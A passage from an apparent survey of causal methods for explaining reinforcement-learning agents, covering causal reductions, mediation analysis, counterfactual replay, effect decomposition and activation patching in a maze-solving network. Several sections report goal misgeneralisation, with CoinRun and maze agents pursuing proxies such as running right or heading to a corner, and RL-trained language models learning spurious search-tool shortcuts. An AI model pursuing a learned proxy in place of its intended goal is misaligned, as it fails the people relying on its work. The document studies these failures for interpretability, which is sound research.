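Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for a single quantity that explains why some episodes earn more reward than others. At each step they add a small random shift δAₜ to the action Aₜ that the policy has chosen. They then learn two functions:

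Z = τ(states and actions)  
J = ω(shifts)

Z summarises what happened in the episode, and J summarises how the experimenter interfered. A small causal model connects them to the total reward Y. In this model, J changes Z, and Z changes Y in a straight line:

Y = αZ + noise

The researchers train τ, ω and the small model together so that the model responds to the shifts as the full simulation does. They build τ by adding up separate contributions from each variable at each time step, which lets them plot which values go with high or low reward, and when.

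Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems with additive noise, at most one summary exactly matches the system's response to every possible shift, apart from changes of scale and the addition of a constant. This matters because if several different summaries fit equally well, any one of them would be a poor explanation. They don't prove that an exact summary exists for every trained agent.

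They first applied the method to two policies that swing a pendulum upright and try to keep it there. One policy earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. This was unexpected, since the task is symmetrical and starting positions were random. For the other policy, according to ω, more negative torque late in the episode would increase the reward. They checked its behaviour and found it often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then swung it through a full turn to recover.

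They also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. Reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls supported this.

These discoveries are useful, but they show what affects reward, not which information the policy uses. In the key-door room, a similar method might show that fetching the key matters, but not whether the agent looks at the door before deciding to fetch it. The method suits tasks with continuous actions, such as torque, though Kekić and colleagues say it could be adapted to discrete actions. They also say that agents which see images may need an extra step to turn the images into suitable variables. One advantage of the method is that small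 shifts are less likely than a redesigned maze to put the agent in a situation it has never met.

Herlau and Larsen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, search directly for a mediator. Their agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They look for an event Z that either happens during an episode (Z = 1) or doesn't (Z = 0). The cause is a choice between two policies. Policy a tries to earn the reward, while policy b tries to make Z happen and then hands over to policy a. They learn Z and policy b together by maximising

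(E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a))

This is Pearl's natural indirect effect, called the PIE here. The first factor is large if policy a gets more reward in episodes with the event than in episodes without it. The second is large if policy b can make the event happen more often than policy a does. "Reaching the goal" would score well on the first factor but not on the second, because both policies would then have the same objective.

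The learned event corresponded closely to opening the door. Policy a earned an average reward of 0.41 in episodes with the event and 0 in episodes without it. Policy b made the event happen 79% of the time, and the average reward rose from 0.24 under policy a to 0.30. If policy a earns nothing without the event, it must make the event happen in about 0.24 / 0.41 = 59% of episodes, which gives an effect on average reward of roughly 0.41 × (0.79 − 0.59) = 0.08.

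For comparison, Herlau and Larsen trained a classifier to find an event that separated successful episodes from unsuccessful ones. The event separated them slightly better, with a difference in reward of 0.43 instead of 0.41. But a policy trained to bring about this event did so only 27% of the time, no more often than policy a, which suggests that an event can predict success without being a useful goal for the agent.

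The first factor compares episodes that policy a produced on its own, so it measures association. If the door is easier to open in rooms where the goal is also easier to reach, the formula will overestimate the door's effect. The method also needs a policy with room for improvement, as Herlau and Larsen acknowledge. If policy a already opened the door in every episode, the second factor would be zero, and the search could not identify the door even though the agent had to open it.

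## Comparing agents that were trained or built differently

Changing a trained agent's environment can show which features it responds to, but not why it came to respond to those rather than others. To find out why, researchers vary the training regime (the environments, reward and algorithm) or the type of network, then give all the resulting agents the same tests.

### Rewards in one quarter of a room

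Déletang and colleagues trained two more agents, again called A and B, to collect a reward in a square room. Both started each episode at a random position. In agent A's training the reward could be anywhere, while in agent B's it was always in the southern quarter. The researchers then moved the reward around the room and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes:

| Location of the reward | Agent A's success rate | Agent B's success rate |
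|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

A test with only southern rewards would have found no real difference between the agents. Agent B does worst in the north, the quarter furthest from its training rewards, and the researchers suggest that it generalises somewhat to nearby places. But east and west are equally far from the south, and nothing in the described training favours the west, so the difference between those two quarters may be an accident of one training run.

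The success rates also don't show what agent B does when it fails. It might walk south, where the reward used to be, which would suggest that it navigates by location rather than by looking for the reward. Or it might wander aimlessly, which would suggest that it can't cope with the new situation at all.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. If it stops acting sensibly, its capabilities have failed to generalise.

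Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Only the coin gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

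An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers think the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

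The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. An agent that ran past the coin in those levels received no reward, so running to the end now brought less reward than fetching the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also reproduced the original failure. They found that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

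A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed to remove a shortcut therefore depends on the task and on what varies.

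### Which proxy did the agent learn?

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent gets the same reward whether it heads for the coin, heads for the wall behind it, or keeps moving right. To distinguish the last two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

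The same network has a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The researchers compared its estimates on images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right. The two outputs depend on different features even though they share most of the network, so a researcher who studies only the critic could draw the wrong conclusion about the policy.

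An agent can also come to pursue a genuine mediator for its own sake. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

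Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether an agent that fails is still pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)  
p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first explanation averages over rewards R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed rules d that map observations to actions. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each reward or rule. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation predicts its path better than the second, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

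They tried this on four kinds of path through a grid. A lower score means that the explanation fits better:

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
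| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies all four correctly, but the researchers generated these paths with simple rules rather than by training agents. They also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Variety in training and interpretable features

CoinRun has endless different levels, but the agents didn't learn from this variety to look for the coin because its position never varied. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues proposed a related idea about how variety affects a network's internal features.

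"Understanding RL Vision" describes an agent trained to play CoinRun. The researchers calculated how much the activations in one layer contributed to the agent's estimate of future reward, then grouped these contributions into a few features, many of which corresponded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check that the agent used the buzzsaw feature, they edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received it. The share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised this share to 32.20%, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

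The researchers found interpretable features mainly in this layer, which identifies objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, but not their basic appearance or the rules of the game. This led to the "diversity hypothesis" that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, when its training environments vary enough at that level, and not otherwise.

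To test it, they trained two agents on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable. The table gives the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
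| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the training scores did not reveal that they had learned different things. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each one, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

The trend is clear, but the judgements behind it were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

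They think variety in the training levels leads to interpretable features by making the agent learn things that apply to new levels. The experiment can't confirm this, because adding levels improved both generalisation and interpretability. Separating the two would require agents that generalise equally well after training on different amounts of variety.

Other results from the same study give mixed support for the hypothesis. The researchers tried to generate images that strongly activate particular neurons, but beyond the first layer they got only clouds of colour. This fits the hypothesis, since the game's graphics vary so little. But a simple version of the hypothesis also predicts that training on randomly generated graphics should help, and it didn't. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only when the task requires the agent to deal with it.

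The hypothesis also concerns whether people can interpret a network's features, not whether the policy relies on them. Hilton and colleagues note that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could raise its estimate of future reward in response to either. When Langosco and colleagues separated the two, their critic's estimate didn't respond to the coin. They used a slightly different version of the game and a different network, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier findings, but it shows that training on many layouts doesn't guarantee that an agent will rely on the coin.

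### A meaningless cue and a search tool

Language models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools can learn similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

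The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, for which Python is useful. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. They paired three cues with searching: a line that looked like the label of a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer inside special tags. None of these cues indicated whether a question required a search.

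The researchers then gave the trained agents new mathematics questions, each with and without the cue. They took these from DeepMath, the source of the mathematics questions used in training, and from GSM8K, a separate set of easier ones:

| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath searches, with cue (%) | Without cue (%) | GSM8K searches, with cue (%) | Without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
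| Web-index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In agents trained without a cue, adding one raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points, so the effect came from training rather than from the wording alone.

The final answers often don't reveal the problem, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K questions but got 83.0% right, compared with 84.4% without the label.

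The researchers also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with programming to the mathematics questions: a notebook header, the first line of a Python script and a tag with the word "code". On factual questions, these cues had about the same effect on Python use in agents trained with them as in agents trained without them, so the agents had not learned a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because a cue can become linked to a tool only if the agent learns to use the tool well. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. Their explanation is plausible, because training has little successful tool use to reinforce if the agent isn't improving. But they compared only two tools, and the questions and cues also differed. A stronger test would use one tool and one set of questions,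 and vary how well the agent learns to use the tool.

Swapping the cues separated the agent's competence with a tool from the meaning of the cue. When the programming cues accompanied factual questions, the agent learned to search well, but the cues later raised its search rate on mathematics questions by at most 3.5 points. A perfect correlation between a cue and a well-learned tool was therefore not enough to create a strong shortcut. Pairing the search cues with mathematics questions produced no clear increase in Python use.

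The researchers conclude that shortcuts form more easily when a cue and a tool are related in meaning. The answer-format instruction fits this conclusion less well, because it doesn't mention searching but caused the largest increase on DeepMath. They point out that search-based systems often use this format. The instruction came after the question, whereas the other cues came before it, so its position may have mattered too.

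They used the same instruction to test how reliable a cue has to be. The first column below gives the share of training questions with the cue that were factual:

| Share that were factual (%) | Increase in searches on DeepMath (points) | Increase on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

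The shortcut largely disappears somewhere between 80% and 70%, at least for this cue. In CoinRun, by contrast, exceptions in just 2% of levels made a large difference. One likely reason is that an agent that misses the coin gets no reward, while one that searches unnecessarily loses nothing if its answer is still correct.

The researchers then trained agents with a penalty, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points. When a cue was present, accuracy on GSM8K was between 91.8% and 92.8%, compared with 81.6% to 86.4% for agents trained without the penalty. These results cover only mathematics questions, where the agents almost stopped searching, so they don't show whether the agents had learned to recognise when a search is necessary or just to search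 less.

### Decision trees and neural networks

The type of model can also affect which route an agent takes, as it did for the agent without a memory layer that used its position to record a cue. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, compare neural networks with policies made of decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs by testing one feature at a time. Their method starts with a simple policy F₀ and repeatedly adds a small tree hₖ that changes the policy in the direction that should increase reward:

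F_K = F₀ + ε · Σₖ hₖ

Here ε sets the size of each step. They trained both kinds of policy with PPO and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

One experiment used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. A room contained a red, a green and a blue ball, and a written mission told the agent which one to pick up. The researchers also placed a red box next to the correct ball or a wrong ball, or left it out. The trees earned more reward in every case, which the researchers take as evidence that the trees are better at ignoring misleading features.

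Fuhrer and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's output. For the action of picking up the ball, the correct ball had the highest SHAP score in the trees, followed by the mission. In the neural network, the mission had a negative score, and the network relied heavily on the squares around the ball. They conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations.

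These scores are weaker evidence than the experiment with the box. They describe one action in one successful episode, and they measure how much each feature contributed to an output rather than what the agent would do if a feature changed. To find out whether the network uses the mission, an experimenter could change only the mission and see whether the agent picks up a different ball.

Even the box experiment doesn't establish that trees are less prone to shortcuts, because the trees also did better than the neural network in the conditions that matched training. A policy that hasn't fully learned a task may fail when the box moves even if it doesn't rely on the box. The trees also did better on several ordinary MiniGrid tasks, including one where the agent has to go to a particular door, in which their average reward was 0.96 and the neural network's was 0.60.

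The two kinds of policy also received their inputs in different forms. The trees treated each combination of an object's type, colour and state as a separate category, so a red box and a red ball had no input in common. The neural network received type and colour as separate inputs, so the two objects shared the input for "red". In a related experiment, adding an irrelevant object to the room harmed the neural network more when the object shared a colour or shape with the balls, while the trees coped with all the objects. The form of the input could explain this difference, so researchers would need to give both models the same inputs to find out how much the trees themselves contribute.

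### How many agents are enough?

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether agents prefer colour or shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a general preference for colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this task and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They found that agents learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents trained identically except for the random seed could have different preferences, and a few behaved very differently from the rest.

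Running one agent for more episodes describes that agent more precisely, but not what its training regime usually produces. Even testing five agents leaves a lot of uncertainty about the regime. If it produced a certain preference in only 55% of agents, all five would still have that preference about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

Yang and colleagues trained only one agent in each condition. Their main finding is fairly secure, because three different cues all made agents search unnecessarily. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is less certain, since it depends on one agent at each level and a single cue.

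Comparing saved copies of one agent from different points in its training avoids differences between seeds. Researchers have used such comparisons to study how planning develops in a Sokoban agent. But the agent's general competence also changes during training, so a later copy may succeed more often because it has begun to use a new variable or because it has become better at something else.

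## Asking what would have happened in a single episode

The experiments so far give averages over many episodes or many agents. To answer a counterfactual query, we keep the circumstances of one past episode, change one thing, and work out how the rest of the episode would have gone.

For example, if agent A fetched the key in one particular closed room, its averages imply only a roughly even chance that it would have left the key had the door been open. Rerunning that episode with the door open could give a definite answer, because the room's layout determines whether the key lies on the agent's way.

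### The three steps

The standard procedure comes from Judea Pearl. It starts from a model in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random input U, which stands for everything the model leaves out. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) lists three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the random inputs from what happened in the episode.
2. Action: set the chosen variable to its new value.
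3. Prediction: run the model forward with the inferred random inputs.

An ordinary intervention skips the first step and draws new random inputs, so it predicts what will happen in a new episode. The full procedure is used to work out what would have happened in a past one.

### Rewinding a simulator

An analyst with a simulator doesn't have to infer the random inputs, because the simulator can store the seed that produced them. Déletang and colleagues write a recorded episode as a trace:

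τ = (ω, s₁, x₁), (ω, s₂, x₂), …, (ω, s_T, x_T)

Here ω is the seed, sₜ combines the world state and the agent's memory state, and xₜ combines the observation and the action. Changing ω at the first step produces a new episode. Keeping ω and changing the state at step 2 produces a new branch of the old one:

τ′ = (ω, s₁, x₁), (ω, s₂′, x₂′), …, (ω, s_T′, x_T′)

The analyst has to hold fixed the seed, the policy, and every part of the edited state that isn't under test. The analyst then has to rerun the episode from the edit onward, since the edit may change what the agent sees and does.

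If the analyst opens the door at step 5, the agent's memory may still hold information from the first four steps, when the door was closed, so the branch shows only what the agent would have done if the door had opened at step 5. The analyst has to branch from the start to find out what the agent would have done if the door had been open all along.

Reusing the seed doesn't always give events the same random numbers in both branches. Many simulators take all their random numbers from one stream. Suppose the simulator draws a number for a monster's next move only when the agent is in view. If the agent stays out of view in the new branch, the simulator draws one fewer number, and every later event gets a different number from before. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes this problem in simulations of epidemics, where two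 runs quickly diverge after their first difference. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves it by tying each random number to the event that uses it, such as "monster 3 moves at step 12", so that the same event gets the same number in both branches.

Researchers have begun to use replay to explain why agents built from language models fail. People often explain these failures by reading finished transcripts, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that a transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper proposes testing any suspected cause in the agent's history by restoring the agent to the same state and continuing with a history that differs only in that respect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent take one step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes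 shifts. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by how much replacing the blamed action raises the success rate. Comparing success rates shows what tends to happen from that point on, which is slightly different from how this run would have ended with the same luck.

### Predicting from similar agents

Sometimes the analyst can't rerun the episode, because the agent acts in the physical world or because its owner doesn't allow access. Déletang and colleagues built a small example. Two identical rooms each contain a red and a green reward, and a gate to one of the rooms opens at random. Collecting either reward ends the episode. An unknown agent goes through the left gate and takes the red reward. The analyst wants to know whether it would also have taken the red reward if the right gate had opened instead.

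To answer, the researchers trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones. They recorded how each behaves, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. After the single red choice, the probability that it is the red-loving type is 0.996. A red-loving agent takes red with probability 0.996 and a green-loving one with probability 0.004, so the answer is

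0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

The remaining doubt may come from the prior rather than from real mistakes. With the flat prior that the researchers used, an agent that chose red in every one of 250 episodes would get an estimate of 251/252, or about 0.996.

No one can check the answer directly, because the episode is over and the right gate did not open. Running the same agent in a new episode would be good evidence about its type, but it would still be a different episode.

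The answer also depends heavily on the population of agents the analyst assumes. If only one agent in a thousand loved red, the same observation would give an answer of about 0.20. If there were instead a third type, as common as each of the other two, that takes red in the left room and green in the right, the answer would be about 0.50, because one red choice in the left room fits this type as well as the red-loving one. Déletang and colleagues accept this limitation and say that an analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about an agent without a suitable reference population.

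### Why more data may not settle the answer

If the environment is random, even unlimited data about what each action leads to may not show what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently. For example, an agent can open one of two boxes, each of which contains a reward half the time, and it finds a reward in the first. The second box also contains a reward if one coin toss fills both boxes or neither, but it is empty if the toss decides which box gets the only reward. An analyst who sees only the box that the agent opens cannot distinguish these cases, because each box has a success rate of one half in both.

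*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes. The agent took action a and outcome 2 followed. The question is which outcome would have followed if the agent had taken action a′ instead.

Suppose the environment picks an outcome by laying the four end to end between 0 and 1, each as wide as its probability, and drawing a random point. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 under action a, so the point must lie there. Under action a′, outcome 3 covers exactly that stretch. But if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same stretch belongs to outcome 4. The table shows both answers, along with one from a third mechanism, called Gumbel-max:

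| Outcome | Probability under a | Probability under a′ | Counterfactual, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Counterfactual, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Counterfactual, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

All three mechanisms produce the same probabilities for each action, so no experiment on actions and outcomes can tell them apart.

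Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unreasonable, because switching to a′ makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule it out. Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed outcome i under the original action and pᵢ′ its probability under the new one. The counterfactual outcome can't be a different outcome j if

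pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ

The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3, and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the counterfactual outcome must be 2 or 4.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and gives exact probabilities. It gives each outcome j a random bonus gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the outcome with the highest total:

Y = argmaxⱼ (log pⱼ + gⱼ)

To answer the query, the analyst draws sets of bonuses that would have produced the observed outcome, replaces each pⱼ with pⱼ′, and picks the highest total again. Oberst and Sontag say that data can't distinguish this model from others that give the same probabilities. The answer is only as reliable as the assumption that the environment works this way.

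An analyst can instead calculate the range of answers that all possible mechanisms allow. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), such ranges are often too wide to be useful. In the example above, outcomes 2, 3 and 4 could each have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. The range for the gated rooms is much narrower, from 0.992 to 1. The published answer assumes that an agent's rare mistakes in the two rooms are independent. If the agent would make the same mistake in both rooms, the answer would be 1. The choice of assumption hardly matters because the agents' behaviour is almost deterministic.

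The problem also affects simulators, where it is easy to overlook. Rewinding a simulator gives one definite answer, but another program with the same probabilities may turn the same seed into different events and give a different answer. The method used to sample a policy's actions can also change the answer. To find out whether a policy responds to the door, an analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the policy's action probabilities before and after the edit, rather than a single sampled action.

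Counterfactuals can help people find mistakes even when the model behind them can't be tested. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, treated by a good policy that had full knowledge of the simulator. They removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, then used the records to learn a model of the illness and a new treatment policy. The new policy was worse than the old one, but standard estimates rated it better, and the average over counterfactual episodes was just as optimistic. Still, the individual counterfactuals showed which patients to look at. In 10% of the records, the patient died and the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose.

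### Splitting an effect between agents and environment

An action can affect the outcome by changing the environment or by changing what agents do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these effects in a version of the sepsis simulator where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. They compare three versions of one failed episode, all with the same random inputs:

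- In the first version, the AI recommends a different treatment at one step, and both then respond as they normally would.
- The second is the episode as it happened.
- In the third, the AI's original recommendation stands and its later ones are also unchanged, but the clinician takes the actions from the first version.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. It measures how much the new recommendation would have helped through changes in the clinician's actions alone.

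The researchers set how much the clinician trusted the AI, so they could check the measure against that level. The clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as it should, when the clinician never overrode the AI. At a trust level of 0.6, the effect was above 0.75 for nearly 40% of the alternative recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. In those cases, it would be wrong to conclude that the recommended treatment was itself much better.

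Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, extend this to a complete split of an action's effect. Let Y be the outcome as it happened, Y_new the outcome after the new action, and Y_mix the outcome if the original action stands but all later actions come from the new version. Then

total effect = Y_new − Y  
part through agents = Y_mix − Y  
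part through the environment = Y_new − Y_mix

The first part is the PIE of the action with all later actions as the mediator, so any interaction counts towards the environment's part. In one failed treatment, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 came from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 0.446 from the patient's condition.

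They also tested the method in a grid world where a language model instructs two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Coloured squares on the agents' routes carry random penalties, which are much smaller for an agent carrying an object of the same colour. In the original episode, both agents delivered pink objects, and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then made the second agent pick up a green object instead, and the language model sent it to a different delivery point. In one sampled counterfactual, the total reward was 199.0. The first agent received the same penalties as before (25, 25, 15 and 5) because its circumstances hadn't changed. The second agent's new penalties had to be sampled because it had never taken that route. Another sample with the same moves gave a total reward of 209.0.

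To find the part of the effect that passes through agents, the researchers kept the second agent's new route but charged penalties as if it still carried the pink object. Going by the published penalties, this would lower the total by over 100 points. The effect through agents is therefore a large loss, which is outweighed by a slightly larger gain through the environment.

The split also depends on which action the analyst changes. When the researchers changed the language model's instruction instead, the second agent picked up the same green object and took the same route, so the total effect was the same. But the whole effect then counted as passing through agents, because an instruction can affect the environment only if an agent follows it. With a single agent, the same definitions would separate the part of the effect that passes through its own later decisions from the rest, though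 they wouldn't show which activations produced those decisions.

To make the counterfactuals definite, both studies assume that each variable's possible values have an order and that a higher random input never produces a lower value. This is the end-to-end mechanism from the four-outcome example, so the analyst still has to choose the order. In a test where the researchers knew the true mechanism, some wrong orders caused large errors. They didn't know the true mechanism in the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen orders and found similar patterns. But those patterns are averages over many alternative actions, and the split for a single patient could be much more sensitive to the order.

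## Editing goal representations in maze and chess networks

Researchers edit a network's activations while it runs to find out which ones produce the agent's decisions. One of the most closely studied networks solves mazes, and another chooses chess moves. Both are feedforward, meaning they compute each action from the current input and keep no memory between steps. An edit at one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing the state of the maze or board.

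### A maze agent that goes to two places

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. The activations in a convolutional layer form grids called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the input image.

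In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

The researchers first checked whether they could predict this choice. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of these mazes. A regression on three distances was right in 82.4%:

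- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater. Leaving out the first lowers accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. The researchers suspect that the straight-line distance from the decision square independently affects the agent, although an ideal agent would consider only the number of steps. A difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence for this because the two distances usually increase together.

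### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese.

They then tested the claim that these channels affect the agent's actions by encoding where the cheese is. They patched the 11 channels with activations from a second maze. If the claim is right, the agent's action should stay the same when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Otherwise, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

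Across 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

The 11% should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese. The second maze has different walls, so the channels may also encode something about the walls. Alternatively, the network may respond badly to a mixture of two mazes. Either problem could also account for some of the 40%, so the difference of 29 points is a better rough estimate of the effect of the cheese's location.

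The channels may still have worked in the 60% of cases where the preferred action didn't change. The new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square as the old one, or the agent may head for the corner in both cases. To judge how much of the cheese's effect these channels carry, we would need to compare the 40% with how often the preferred action changes when an experimenter moves the real cheese.

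The researchers also compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place (%) | Cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
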